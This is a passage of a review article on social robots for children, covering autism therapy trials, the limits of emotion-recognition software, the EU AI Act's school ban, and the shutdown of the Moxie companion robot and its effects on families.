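Generalisation is the transfer of a skill to new people and places. A child may learn to answer a robot's questions about feelings but still not notice when his sister is upset.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, tested the effect of a home robot by taking it away. They studied 40 autistic children, aged five to nine, who already had a Qrobot at home and had used it for up to three months. Qrobot is a Chinese penguin-shaped desktop robot that talks, tells stories and runs quizzes. The researchers randomly assigned half the families to keep using it as usual and asked the others to put it out of sight for eight weeks.

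| Average score | Kept the robot: start → week 8 | Robot removed: start → week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Social motivation, rated by guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading feelings from pictures of eyes (child's test, out of 28) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

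The children who kept the robot became calmer, while those who lost it became more sociable. One mother in the first group said her son took the robot to a corner when guests came. A boy in the other group began bringing his mother picture books and asking her to read. Meng and colleagues suggest that a predictable companion may be a "comfort trap", because soothing the child reduces the need to deal with less predictable people.

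There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. The guardians knew whether the robot had been taken away, and those who had put it away may have looked harder for signs of progress. The picture test is less open to that problem, and its results point the same way. But by chance, the children who lost the robot had also been diagnosed with autism for longer. The groups differed by 0.9 to 1.75 standard deviations on the social measures, and it is hard to believe that eight weeks without the robot produced differences several times the average of 0.32 in Zhang and colleagues' pooled analysis.

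Eleven of the 18 guardians who stayed in the group without a robot said that they now did more with their child, such as reading or playing outside, and nine reported more television or tablet time. The extra attention may have produced the gains. That would still matter to a family deciding whether to buy a robot, because it would mean that the robot had been replacing some of that attention.

The trial also offers some evidence on emotional dependence. Families had instructions to watch for lasting distress, and the interviews revealed none. One guardian said the child asked a few times where the robot was and adapted after about a week. These children had the robot for three months at most, so longer attachments may be harder to break.

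The Yale robot seems to have done better than Qrobot at helping children use their new skills with people, and its design may explain why. Several of its games needed the caregiver, and its gaze directed the child back to her, whereas a child could play with Qrobot alone. The roboticist Maja Matarić also put robots in the homes of autistic children, and MIT Technology Review reports that many of the children became more engaged with their parents and siblings. Meng and colleagues recommend designing the product to help children use what they learn with other people. A robot could end each activity by sending the child to ask somebody how they feel, and it could shorten its sessions over time.

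### The objection that training teaches masking

Some autistic writers object to the goal of this therapy, whether a person or a robot delivers it. They argue that it teaches children to mask, which means hiding autistic traits and acting as other people expect, for instance by forcing eye contact or holding still when rocking would be calming. Many autistic adults describe masking as exhausting and say that childhood therapy taught them to do it. On this view, a robot that rewards "normal" behaviour without tiring does the same harm more efficiently.

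In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed a theory he calls the double empathy problem. He argues that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, so they share the difficulty. If he is right, therapy that drills only the autistic child leaves all the work to that child.

The objection fits parts of the trials well. Praising a child for copying a meaningless hand position comes close to rewarding obedience. The Yale survey counted more eye contact as progress. DREAM's measure of engagement has the same problem, since a child who looks away to listen would seem less engaged. The severity scores in the Dutch trial are also questionable. The clinician rates how autistic the child's behaviour looks, so a child who has learned to hide their autism would score as improved.

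Defenders of the therapy reply that much of what it teaches gives children more control over their own lives. Scassellati and colleagues call joint attention a foundation for conversation and for understanding another person's point of view, and a child who can share attention can show people what interests him. The Dutch programme's targets included asking for help and protesting, and a child who can protest is better able to refuse a therapy he dislikes.

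This reply works for some skills but not others. Asking for help benefits the child, while eye contact mostly benefits the people around him. The trials can't settle the question because they barely measured how hard the training was on the children. The Dutch team gave a stress questionnaire to the parents but not to the children. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues propose letting children choose between therapy with and without the robot and recording their reasons. Researchers could also ask older children whether the sessions tire them, and follow them long enough to learn whether they use the skills when nobody is rewarding them.

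### Huggable, a bear with a person behind it

Hospitals have tried using social robots to comfort children rather than train them. At Boston Children's Hospital, *child life specialists* help young patients cope by playing with them and preparing them for treatment, but they can't be with every child all day. So researchers from the hospital, MIT and Northeastern University tested Huggable, a robotic teddy bear with animated eyes on a screen.

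*Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan, 2019) reports a trial with 54 children aged 3 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each child to a session with a teleoperated robot bear called Huggable, a similar bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear and a member of staff. MIT News' *Study: Social robots can benefit hospitalized children* reports that a specialist in the corridor watched through a camera and spoke through Huggable, while software raised the pitch of her voice to make it sound childlike. She sang nursery rhymes with the younger children and played I Spy with the older ones.

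Children who met Huggable reported happier feelings than those who had the plush bear, and they spoke more joyfully. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *'Huggable,' a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, 93 per cent called the robot fun, compared with 75 per cent for the plush bear. Parents thought their children's pain had eased. The tablet bear was rated about as fun as the robot, so the robot's body may have added little to the fun. Wristbands that recorded signs of stress showed no significant difference between the groups.

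Those percentages come from a small number of children. The researchers left five of the 18 children assigned to Huggable out of the analysis because the equipment failed, or because the children would not wear the wristbands or were afraid of the bear. If the ratings cover only the remaining 13, then 93 per cent means about a dozen children, and leaving out frightened children will have made the robot look more popular than it was.

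Huggable is good evidence that a shy or bored child may talk more readily to a bear than to an adult. In several sessions, parents also joined the games without being asked. But a trained specialist supplied the bear's warmth and jokes, so the trial doesn't show whether a robot could comfort children by itself. Most of the children didn't know about the specialist. They asked the bear personal questions and invited it back to meet their families, and some gave it a pillow to rest on. This seems a mild deception for a half-hour session in hospital, especially as a caring adult was listening.

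The team eventually wants to build an autonomous bear that children could take home. Kevin Hommel, a psychologist at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, told MIT News he wanted to know whether children would stay interested over a longer period, which researchers cannot learn from a single session. Thunberg, Lagerstedt and colleagues (2025), who studied companion robots for autistic children at the dentist, also recommend caution and fitting the robot to the child.

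### Robots without a script

The DREAM, Yale and Dutch robots used material that people had prepared, and Huggable spoke a specialist's words. Scassellati and colleagues gave their robot a fixed stock of stories and responses, which lasted a month but would not have lasted much longer, and they called generating new content automatically a core challenge. An LLM could remove this limit by producing new stories and responses.

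There is still very little evidence about LLM robots for autistic children or children with other special needs. In *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy*, a Yale dissertation from August 2025, Ramnauth claims the first use of foundation models, the broad class of AI models that includes LLMs, to deliver unscripted therapy. Some of the robots in the dissertation are for autistic adults. TalBot, the word-guessing robot for preschoolers with language difficulties, is another early system. Even the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered all children, had few results from generative robots. The trials in which clinicians measured children's progress tested older technology. The Dutch team recruited its patients in 2015 and 2016, and DREAM collected its clinic data in 2017 and 2018.

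The results of these trials may not apply to an LLM robot. Therapists turned to robots partly because robots are predictable, and an LLM may word the same request differently each time or respond irrelevantly to a garbled sentence. For a child who finds uncertainty hard, that could remove the main advantage over a person. DREAM's supervisor could also step in because the robot had a short list of possible actions, but nobody can check an improvised sentence in the second before the robot says it. ELLA's researchers avoided most of this problem by reading the stories in advance. A therapist could do the same for an autistic child, though this would take up some of the time the robot was meant to save.

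## Robots that read children's emotions

Therapists adjust to how a child seems to feel, slowing down if the child is upset or changing the game if the child is bored. In the clinic trials, an adult did much of this for the robot. A robot working alone would need emotion recognition software, which estimates a person's feelings from their face, voice, movements and words.

### From a face to a reply

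The software first turns a recording into measurements. One program locates points on the child's face in each video frame and estimates which muscles are moving, such as those that raise the cheeks. Others track the body, measure the pitch and loudness of the voice, and transcribe the child's speech. Some researchers also use a wristband that records heart rate and skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal.

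People then watch recordings and rate how the child seems to feel, and a model learns which measurements go with which ratings. It uses these to predict how the same people would rate a new recording. If they misread a child, the model learns the same mistake.

*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to rate emotions. Some systems choose from a list, often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Others use scales, usually *valence*, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal*, which runs from inactive to activated. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal.

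The software can use the estimate in conversation by adding it to the LLM's prompt. Suppose Hannah's plush rabbit had a camera and a detector. The LLM would still receive the garbled "I'm Sam, my tower broke", but with a note that the child is probably sad. It would be more likely to generate "Oh no, your poor tower!" than a cheerful question about blocks. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) presents a robot whose replies also depend on how the speaker's face changes during the conversation.

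According to *Emo-H2A* (2026), existing systems usually choose a robot's expression after the reply is finished, by labelling the reply's emotion and playing a preset expression to match. Emo-H2A instead takes valence and arousal from the LLM's internal state as it generates each fragment of text, so the robot's face can move along with the words.

A multimodal LLM, which accepts sound and images as well as text, needs no separate detector. Depending on its instructions, it can give an emotion label, a score or an explanation. Wu and colleagues report that such models now compete with specialised ones and handle a wider range of tasks. But an explanation can sound convincing even when the estimate is wrong.

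### Thirty-five children in Japan and Serbia

Autistic children show their feelings in very different ways, so a model that suits one child may misjudge another. In *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018), Rudovic, Lee and colleagues tested whether adapting a model to each child would help.

Researchers recorded 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia. Each child had one 25-minute session in which a NAO robot acted out emotions for the child to recognise and imitate, while a therapist controlled the robot. A camera and microphone in the background recorded the session, and a wristband measured heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and movement.

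Five therapists then watched the recordings and rated valence, arousal and engagement continuously from −1 to +1. For engagement, +1 meant that the child paid full attention and responded at once, and −1 meant that the child ignored every prompt or walked away. The researchers averaged the ratings of the three therapists who agreed best and treated the average as the correct rating.

The researchers first trained one model on data from all the children. They then copied parts of it for each country, each gender and finally each child, and adjusted each copy to fit the data for that group or child. The table shows agreement as an intra-class correlation, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A score of 0.6 does not mean that the model was right 60 per cent of the time.

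| Agreement | Valence | Arousal | Engagement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists with one another | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| One model for all children, with the therapists' combined rating | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Personalised model, with the therapists' combined rating | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Personalising the model raised agreement by only 0.05 on average, but it significantly improved engagement estimates for 31 of the 35 children, valence estimates for 24 and arousal estimates for 23. Estimates got worse for some children, including the two girls in the Japanese group, because the model had too little data on Japanese girls.

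The personalised model matched the combined rating slightly better than the therapists matched one another. This comparison favours the model, because averaging three ratings smooths out each therapist's quirks, and the average is easier to predict than any one person's rating. Rudovic and colleagues caution that the result does not show that people are worse judges.

The test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers randomly assigned 40 per cent of each child's data to training and another 40 per cent to testing. The data came from some 15 hours of sessions and had about 500,000 points, or roughly ten a second. If the researchers split the data point by point, as their description suggests, most test points came a fraction of a second before or after a training point. The study therefore doesn't show how well the model would do with the same child a week later, or with a new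 child.

In 48 per cent of the data from real sessions, at least one source was missing, for example because the child had turned away or refused the wristband. In Japan the wristband alone gave agreement above 0.5, but in Serbia it gave about 0.3, partly because the children there moved more, which spoiled the readings. The Serbian children were also older on average and scored higher for autism severity, so such differences may not be due to culture.

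All the estimates were made from recordings after the sessions ended, so the robot never acted on them. MIT Media Lab's *Personalized Machine Learning for Autism Therapy* says the technology needs more work with clinicians before everyday use.

### What newer models can do

Most of the progress since then has been with adults. MultiMediate, a yearly contest in which research teams estimate people's engagement from recordings, included children for the first time in 2026 (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture*, 2026). The children played freely at a touchscreen table with another child or a robot. Raters judged whether each child was pursuing a goal, playing aimlessly, seeking an adult or not playing, and how social the play was, from solitary to cooperative.

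On adult conversations, the best team scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect. On play between a child and a robot, the best scores were 0.58 for engagement with the task and 0.46 for social engagement. The adult and child scores use different statistics, so they can be compared only roughly, and the child–robot test had just six sessions. Funk and colleagues scored the children's data only at moments when all the raters agreed, which probably left out the hardest cases. Most children played silently with the robot, so the models had little speech to analyze.

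The winning team used a multimodal model from Google to capture the context of the adult conversations (Yu, Ghazali and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions*). They could not use it on the children, because the organisers shared measurements instead of videos to protect the children's privacy. The contest therefore gives no evidence on how well the newest models work with children.

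### Does a face show a feeling?

No model can detect a feeling that the child's behaviour does not reveal. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined the common belief that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. They cite an analysis of 47 studies, which found that people made the expected face in about 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average. People can also scowl when they are not angry, and few studies report how often the expected face appears without the emotion.

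Children's emotions are also hard to read from their faces and voices. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers filmed families at home over four days. In situations that observers classed as anger, children scowled 16 per cent of the time and raised their voices 42 per cent of the time. In another study, preschoolers smiled and said thank you when an adult gave them a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses, so a robot that relied on smiles would have recorded them as happy.

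Other researchers find more information in faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is compatible with Barrett's objection, because a pattern that is clear across thousands of videos can still reveal little about one child at one moment. Her objection is weaker against systems that use more than the face, because she and her colleagues accept that infants' faces, together with their voices and body movements, reliably signal distress, interest and arousal.

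The objection is more serious for autistic children because their expressions may differ from those a model was trained on. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture and found differences in how autistic and non-autistic adults moved their faces to express anger, happiness and sadness. *Hidden social and emotional competencies in autism spectrum disorders* reports that the dropped jaw typical of surprise appeared in non-autistic participants but not in autistic ones. A detector that relies on a dropped jaw to identify surprise would miss it in the autistic participants.

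Rudovic and colleagues trained their model on data from autistic children, but this solves only part of the problem. If Milton's double empathy theory is right, non-autistic raters will misread autistic children, and the model will learn their errors. The study's rating guide listed looking elsewhere as a sign of indifference, so it has the same weakness as DREAM's reliance on eye contact.

A robot may be useful without knowing what a child feels. Engagement is a narrower target because much of it is visible, such as whether a child answers or walks away. The therapists agreed more about engagement than about valence or arousal, and the personalised model estimated engagement best. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) also targets behaviour, using short home videos.

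This is a good reason to prefer engagement estimates for tasks such as deciding when to change the game. But an obedient child can be fully engaged and miserable, so an engagement score cannot replace a check for distress. A maker could also use the score to keep a child playing longer, which helps the maker more than the child.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a child is distressed 5 per cent of the time. A detector catches 80 per cent of the distressed moments and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the calm ones. In 1,000 moments, the child is distressed in 50, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 calm moments. That makes 135 alarms, of which only 40, or about 30 per cent, are right:

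(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

Most alarms are false because the child is calm most of the time. If the child were distressed 30 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. At the original rate of distress, catching every distressed moment would raise the share of correct alarms only from 30 to 34 per cent, but cutting false flags to 2 per cent of calm moments would raise it to 68 per cent. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore ask how often it flags calm children, as well as how much distress it catches.

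A robot could wait for two alarms in a row before responding. If the errors were independent and the distress lasted through both moments, about 77 per cent of double alarms would be right. But errors tend to repeat. If the detector mistakes a boy's happy rocking for distress once, it will probably do so each time he rocks.

The robot's response should therefore do little harm if the child is fine. It could pause, lower its voice, or ask, "Shall we carry on or have a break?" It should not announce, "I can see you're sad", which would usually be wrong and could confuse a child who is learning to name feelings. An LLM prompted with the note "child is sad" will probably treat it as a fact, so the note should give the probability that the child is sad and tell the model to ask the child.

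Even a gentle question becomes annoying if the robot asks it too often. In a 25-minute session divided into ten-second intervals, this detector would raise about 20 alarms, roughly 14 of them false. The robot would have to limit how often it asks, and a child who does not speak would need a button or picture card to answer.

If an adult is present, the robot can alert them. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* tested MiRo-E, an animal-like robot that helps a parent and child calm down together, with a person supervising. Rudovic and colleagues suggest showing estimates to the therapist during a session, or averaging them afterwards to track progress. Averaging reduces random errors but leaves consistent ones. In their example session, the model overestimated how pleasant the child found it, so the average would have made the session look happier than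 it was.

The detector's alarms are also a poor basis for a permanent record. A parent or school reading that a child was "distressed 20 times" would not know that most of those entries were probably mistakes. A lack of alarms does not make it safe to leave a child alone with the robot either, because the detector still misses one distressed moment in five.

### The European ban in schools

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers were worried about the power of schools and employers, and about systems that are unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise. Barrett and colleagues found the same three weaknesses in the evidence for inferring emotions from faces.

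The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or gestures. The European Commission's guidelines allow software to detect that someone is smiling but not to conclude that they are happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The guidelines exclude inferences from written text, so a tutor robot in a classroom could probably respond to the words "I hate this", but not to an angry tone of voice. They also treat attitudes as emotions, so a school robot that estimated a pupil's interest from their face would probably break the rule too.

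The rule applies to every type of school and to pupils of any age. The medical exception covers only therapeutic systems that are medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and schools may use them only as far as strictly necessary. It does not cover monitoring pupils' general well-being or stress. The portable therapy robot from the second DREAM trial was suitable for schools, but a commercial version that inferred emotions from children's faces would need to be a certified medical device to be used there.

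The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the category of prohibited practices, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The amendment delayed the rules for emotion recognition systems used outside schools and workplaces, because the Act classes these systems as high-risk and does not ban them. Their makers, including those of home robots that estimate a child's mood from their face or voice, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The original deadline was August 2026.

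## Moxie: a robot companion whose maker closed

Moxie, a home robot that estimated a child's mood from the face, was on sale in the United States years before the EU wrote its rules. It was blue, stood about 35 centimetres tall on a tabletop, and had large green eyes on a curved screen. Its maker, Embodied, designed it for children of about 5 to 10 and sold it as a way to build social and emotional skills. In December 2024 the company ran out of money, and families learned that the robot would probably stop working within days because it depended on the company's servers.

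### A robot that needed a mentor

The roboticists Maja Matarić and Paolo Pirjanian founded Embodied in 2016. Ackerman reports in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that they began with families of autistic children, who asked for a product their other children could use too.

In Moxie's backstory, an invented institution called the Global Robotics Laboratory had sent it to learn how to be a good friend to people, and the child was its mentor. The idea was that children learn by teaching. Each week had a theme, like kindness or respect, and Moxie set matching missions, such as drawing something, practising a breathing exercise or finding a way to be kind to somebody. Embodied expected children to spend 15 to 20 minutes a day with it at first. If a child wanted much more, the robot acted tired and went to sleep.

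Before he started the company, Pirjanian was already worried that children love a new robot at first but quickly lose interest. At the launch in 2020, twenty people were developing content. They expected to have twelve weeks' worth ready and planned to make enough for a full year.

An LLM can produce new conversation without a team of writers. Axios' *Moxie is an AI robot offering kids a supportive companion* (2024) reports that by May 2024 Moxie used a mix of guided conversation and LLMs. Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Moxie Robot*, identifies OpenAI as the supplier of the AI. Harvey, the Axios reporter's 11-year-old son, tried the robot for about a week. Moxie picked up the reference when he named "Messi" as his favourite footballer, but he took a minute or two to re-engage each time it repeated itself or mispronounced a word. When sensitive subjects came up, Moxie directed him to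 a trusted adult.

Moxie cost $1,500 at launch, including a year of content, and $60 a month after that. By 2024 the price was $799 with no subscription, although Embodied was planning to charge for extra material. Every conversation still ran through servers that the company paid for, so a child who talked to Moxie daily for years cost Embodied more than one who rarely used it, even though both families had paid the same.

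### What Embodied's studies measured

Embodied ran its first study in spring 2019, before Moxie was on sale. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (Hurst, Baynes and colleagues, 2020) reports on 12 pupils with autism or related conditions from one Los Angeles school. Eleven were boys, and the average age was 9.5. Each week for six weeks, each child had three 15-minute sessions, one of them with one or two other children. A licensed therapist ran the sessions, so the study tested Moxie and a therapist together. Most of the researchers worked for Embodied.

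The children's questionnaire scores for emotion regulation rose from 1.75 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their scores for conversation skills rose from 1.88 to 2.29. Self-esteem and friendship skills also improved significantly, but behaviour and interpersonal skills did not.

Hurst and colleagues planned four assessments: at the start, after six weeks without the robot, after six weeks with it, and six weeks after it had gone. They reported only two sets of scores, one from "baseline" and one from the end of the sessions, so readers cannot tell whether the children were already improving before they met Moxie, or whether they kept their gains. If "baseline" means the first assessment, as it does elsewhere in the paper, half of the twelve weeks between the two scores passed without a robot. In the Yale team's study, which had a similar design, scores stayed flat for a month before the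 robot arrived, which made the later rise more convincing.

Moxie's own measurements are harder to believe. The share of the interaction in which children were engaged rose from 1 per cent to 52 per cent. The first figure comes from a brief meeting with an unfamiliar robot, and such a low score suggests a problem with the recording or the software as much as a lack of social skill. Hurst and colleagues also list relational speech, the use of words such as "we" and "us", among the significant gains, but the test result they print for it is too weak to support that.

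In a second study, Embodied sent robots to more than 50 volunteer families and asked parents to rate their children. Embodied's *The Science Behind Moxie* reports that 71 per cent of the children had improved in social skills after a month. The company counted a rise of one point as "some" improvement and a rise of five or more as "significant", which half the children achieved. The 71 per cent must include that half, since the two shares total more than 100.

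Questionnaire scores vary from month to month, and by chance alone about 25 of the 51 children would have gained a point. In the study, 36 did. The difference is probably more than luck, but the parents had volunteered for a robot that was supposed to help, and their hopes could explain much of it. They had also completed the same questionnaires a month before the robot arrived, but Embodied did not report how many children improved in that month without Moxie.

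In its advertising, Embodied presented the share of children who improved as the size of the improvement. Its *Our Story* page told visitors that regular play "has been shown to improve social skills by 71%", and its product page used the same figure to answer a parent's question about social anxiety. Elsewhere, the company stated that its studies were small and preliminary and that Moxie was not a medical device. A later pilot with 17 hospital patients showed that staff could set the robot up and that children enjoyed it, but it did not test whether the children gained any skills. The Moxie that parents bought in 2024 was a robot for open conversation, while the skills studies had tested an earlier version.

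### The closure

Embodied told its customers in the second week of December 2024 that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute, and the company could not find a replacement. Embodied offered no refunds in its *Closing FAQs*, but promised to try to prioritise purchases from the previous 30 days if somebody bought its assets. Families still paying by instalments had to contact the lender about their payments. Embodied's terms allowed it to stop the service at any time without notice, and it described the warning as "a courtesy".

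Some children took the closure very badly. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026), which introduces and excerpts an MIT Technology Review feature, quotes a child wailing in a TikTok video, "I don't want her to leave." One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." Another hoped the company would allow a couple of days for goodbyes. Some families held their own farewells, and Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* quotes one in which the robot said it was "grateful for all the fun chats we've had together".

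These videos went viral and made the reaction look more uniform than the evidence can establish. For *I Don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram the following August and found only 11 separate videos about the shutdown, although Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families, by an estimate they cite. Parents rarely film a child who is unbothered, and some families with a distraught child would not have posted a video either.

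Embodied had told customers that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reported that on 20 December the company announced a plan to do roughly that. The program, OpenMoxie, runs on a computer in the family's home and handles the messages that the robot used to exchange with the company. Families had to install an update on the robot before the old servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest, or it would stop working. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* came with no customer support or guarantees, and the company sent people with questions to a Reddit forum.

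OpenMoxie restores some of the robot's functions. The instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the code, list daily missions, reading and an exercise game among the activities that work, but some newer ones, including a story maker, are missing. Volunteers are now responsible for the software, since Embodied promised no further updates. The number of families who got it running is unknown. Yang and colleagues argue that the technical barrier excluded most families, and regard the release as damage control.

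### Grief is not the same as dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a robot for comfort or company so much that its absence distresses the child or the robot replaces time with other people. The Moxie videos are limited evidence of such distress, because they show children only in the minutes after hearing bad news. A five-year-old who loses a plush rabbit may cry just as hard. To tell dependence from ordinary sadness, someone would have to check whether the children were still upset weeks later, and whether the robot had already been taking time away from friends and family.

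Few long-term studies have looked at children's bonds with robots, and the best-known one ended happily. In 2021 researchers gave 20 families a robot that helped young children learn to read. In *One child called the robot "my little brother"*, Zhao (2025) describes going back four years later, when the children no longer needed it. Eighteen of the 19 families in the follow-up still had the robot. They kept it charged, put it on display or treated it as a kind of pet, and some passed it on with a small ceremony.

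That is good evidence of lasting affection but much weaker evidence about dependence, because families keep old teddy bears too, and these families chose when to stop using the robot. The children who lost their Qrobot in Meng and colleagues' trial showed no lasting distress either, but they had not had it for long.

The nearest controlled evidence comes from adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. They used questionnaires to measure emotional dependence, loneliness, contact with other people and problematic use.

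People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so the chatbot may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Participants were randomly assigned to use voice or text, and the results of that comparison were mixed. Voice users seemed to do better than those who typed, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show what happens to people who go without one.

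There is no trial like this with children. Nobody has measured how many children become dependent on a companion robot, how long their distress lasts when they lose it, or whether they bond more strongly with a robot that uses an LLM than with a scripted one. The adult results are a weak guide, because an adult who types to a chatbot for a few minutes a day knows what it is, but a six-year-old whose robot calls her its mentor may not. A useful study would give some children a companion robot for several months and others a robot without the friendship story, then withdraw both robots on a planned date and track the children's moods and friendships afterwards.

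The shutdown was a rare research opportunity because thousands of children lost the same companion at about the same time. Yang and colleagues avoided interviewing children who had lost their robot, for fear of harming them. Instead, they showed 72 American adults a four-minute film of distressed children and asked who was to blame. Respondents most often blamed the company, though many also blamed parents. They were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue. The survey is a fair record of what outsiders thought after watching the film, but it does not show how the families were doing a month later.

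### What a maker owes a child at the end

Even if few children become dependent on a companion robot, a company that sells one for a six-year-old can expect the child to miss it when it is gone. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied Embodied's announcements and the online reactions to them. They point out that robot makers pay far less attention to the last meeting with a robot than to the first, which they design carefully. In Moxie's case, this left parents to handle the emotional and technical problems and explain the closure to their children.

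A company shutting down a companion robot should first of all give families an end date. Embodied said only that Moxie would likely stop working "within days", and the servers may have run for several more weeks while the company looked for a new owner and then offered OpenMoxie. Parents who held a goodbye in December could find the robot still chatting at New Year. Psychologists use the term *ambiguous loss* for a loss without a clear end, such as a relative who goes missing, and Pataranutaporn (2026) applies it to AI companions. Embodied was trying to help, and a company running out of money may not know when it will close. But it could still have set an early date for the goodbye and treated any extra time as a bonus.

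Embodied considerately included a letter from the Global Robotics Laboratory to help parents explain the news, but it had not planned an ending for the robot. The company wrote weekly missions, so it could have written a last one in 2020 and stored it, perhaps one in which the mentor has taught Moxie enough and it goes home. One of Pataranutaporn's proposed designs is a cloud-shaped companion, only slightly human in character, whose limited life is clear from the first day. However, small children might find a friend they know will not last upsetting for months instead of days.

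Some adults in the survey saw the shutdown as a useful lesson. One compared it to the death of a pet, with parents there to help the child through it. Children do learn from losses that adults help them understand. But Moxie's owners had no warning that an investor would pull out, so they could not prepare their children as parents usually can when an old dog is failing.

Keeping a robot working offline is the most expensive of these duties if a company leaves it to the end, but one of the least expensive if it plans ahead. In 2020 Embodied told Ackerman that 90 per cent of Moxie's processing took place on the robot. Four years later it told families that no interactive features would work without the cloud. OpenMoxie then restored missions and reading using the robot's internal software and a home computer, so at least part of the dependence on Embodied's servers was a design choice. Yang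 and colleagues recommend building robots in layers, so that a child would have every feature with an internet connection, somewhat fewer with only the home network, and play and basic conversation with neither.

Respondents who opposed any duty to keep the service going had a practical objection. If the company is bankrupt, one asked, "Who is funding the operation of this network?" A bankrupt company can't pay for servers, but a rule could require companies to set money aside before they sell their first robot. Yang and colleagues suggest insurance or an escrow fund, which an outside party holds until it is needed. This would raise the price. Embodied failed even after cutting Moxie's price nearly in half, so some makers would probably never launch, an outcome some respondents might accept.

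The maker also owes the family control of its data. Embodied's *Children's Privacy Statement* (2021) allowed the company to store transcripts of a child's speech and measurements of the child's facial expressions for up to 18 months. Parents needed the phone app or a recovery key to delete them. The app was due to stop working along with the servers, so parents without a key had to delete the data before then or trust the company to do it. Embodied promised to delete all personal data when it dissolved, but it also told families that if somebody bought the business, the new owner would get the data and decide how to use it.

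Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, shows what can happen when there is a buyer. The company was once worth over $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. Its assets included users' chats, many of them presumably as private as anything a child told Moxie. The chief legal officers of most American states objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

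In early December a bidder won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI said when it announced the sale that the service would keep running and that adults' accounts and data, including their conversations, would transfer to the buyer, but those of under-18s would not. The exception protects young users' privacy, but any teenager who still had a companion on the platform will lose it.

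Moxie's families would have faced the same conflict if a buyer had come forward. A companion robot remembers a child because somebody stores what the child said, so deleting the record also takes away the companion the child knew. Parents might reasonably choose to keep the record or delete it. A robot that stored its memories on a computer at home would leave that choice to them, whatever happened to the company.

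## Gabbo: watching under-fives with a talking toy

Gabbo, one of Curio's three talking plush toys, is for children as young as three, who are still learning how a conversation works. Embodied built Moxie for older children, who could play at being its mentor. In March 2026 the developmental psychologists Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published the initial report of their project AI in the Early Years. The University of Cambridge, where they work, calls it the first systematic study of how such toys may influence children up to the age of five.

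Gabbo looks like a furry handheld games console with legs, but it has no screen. It costs $99, according to The New York Times' *They’re stuffed animals, they’re also AI chatbots*. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* reports that Gabbo's chatbot comes from OpenAI.

### Fourteen short sessions

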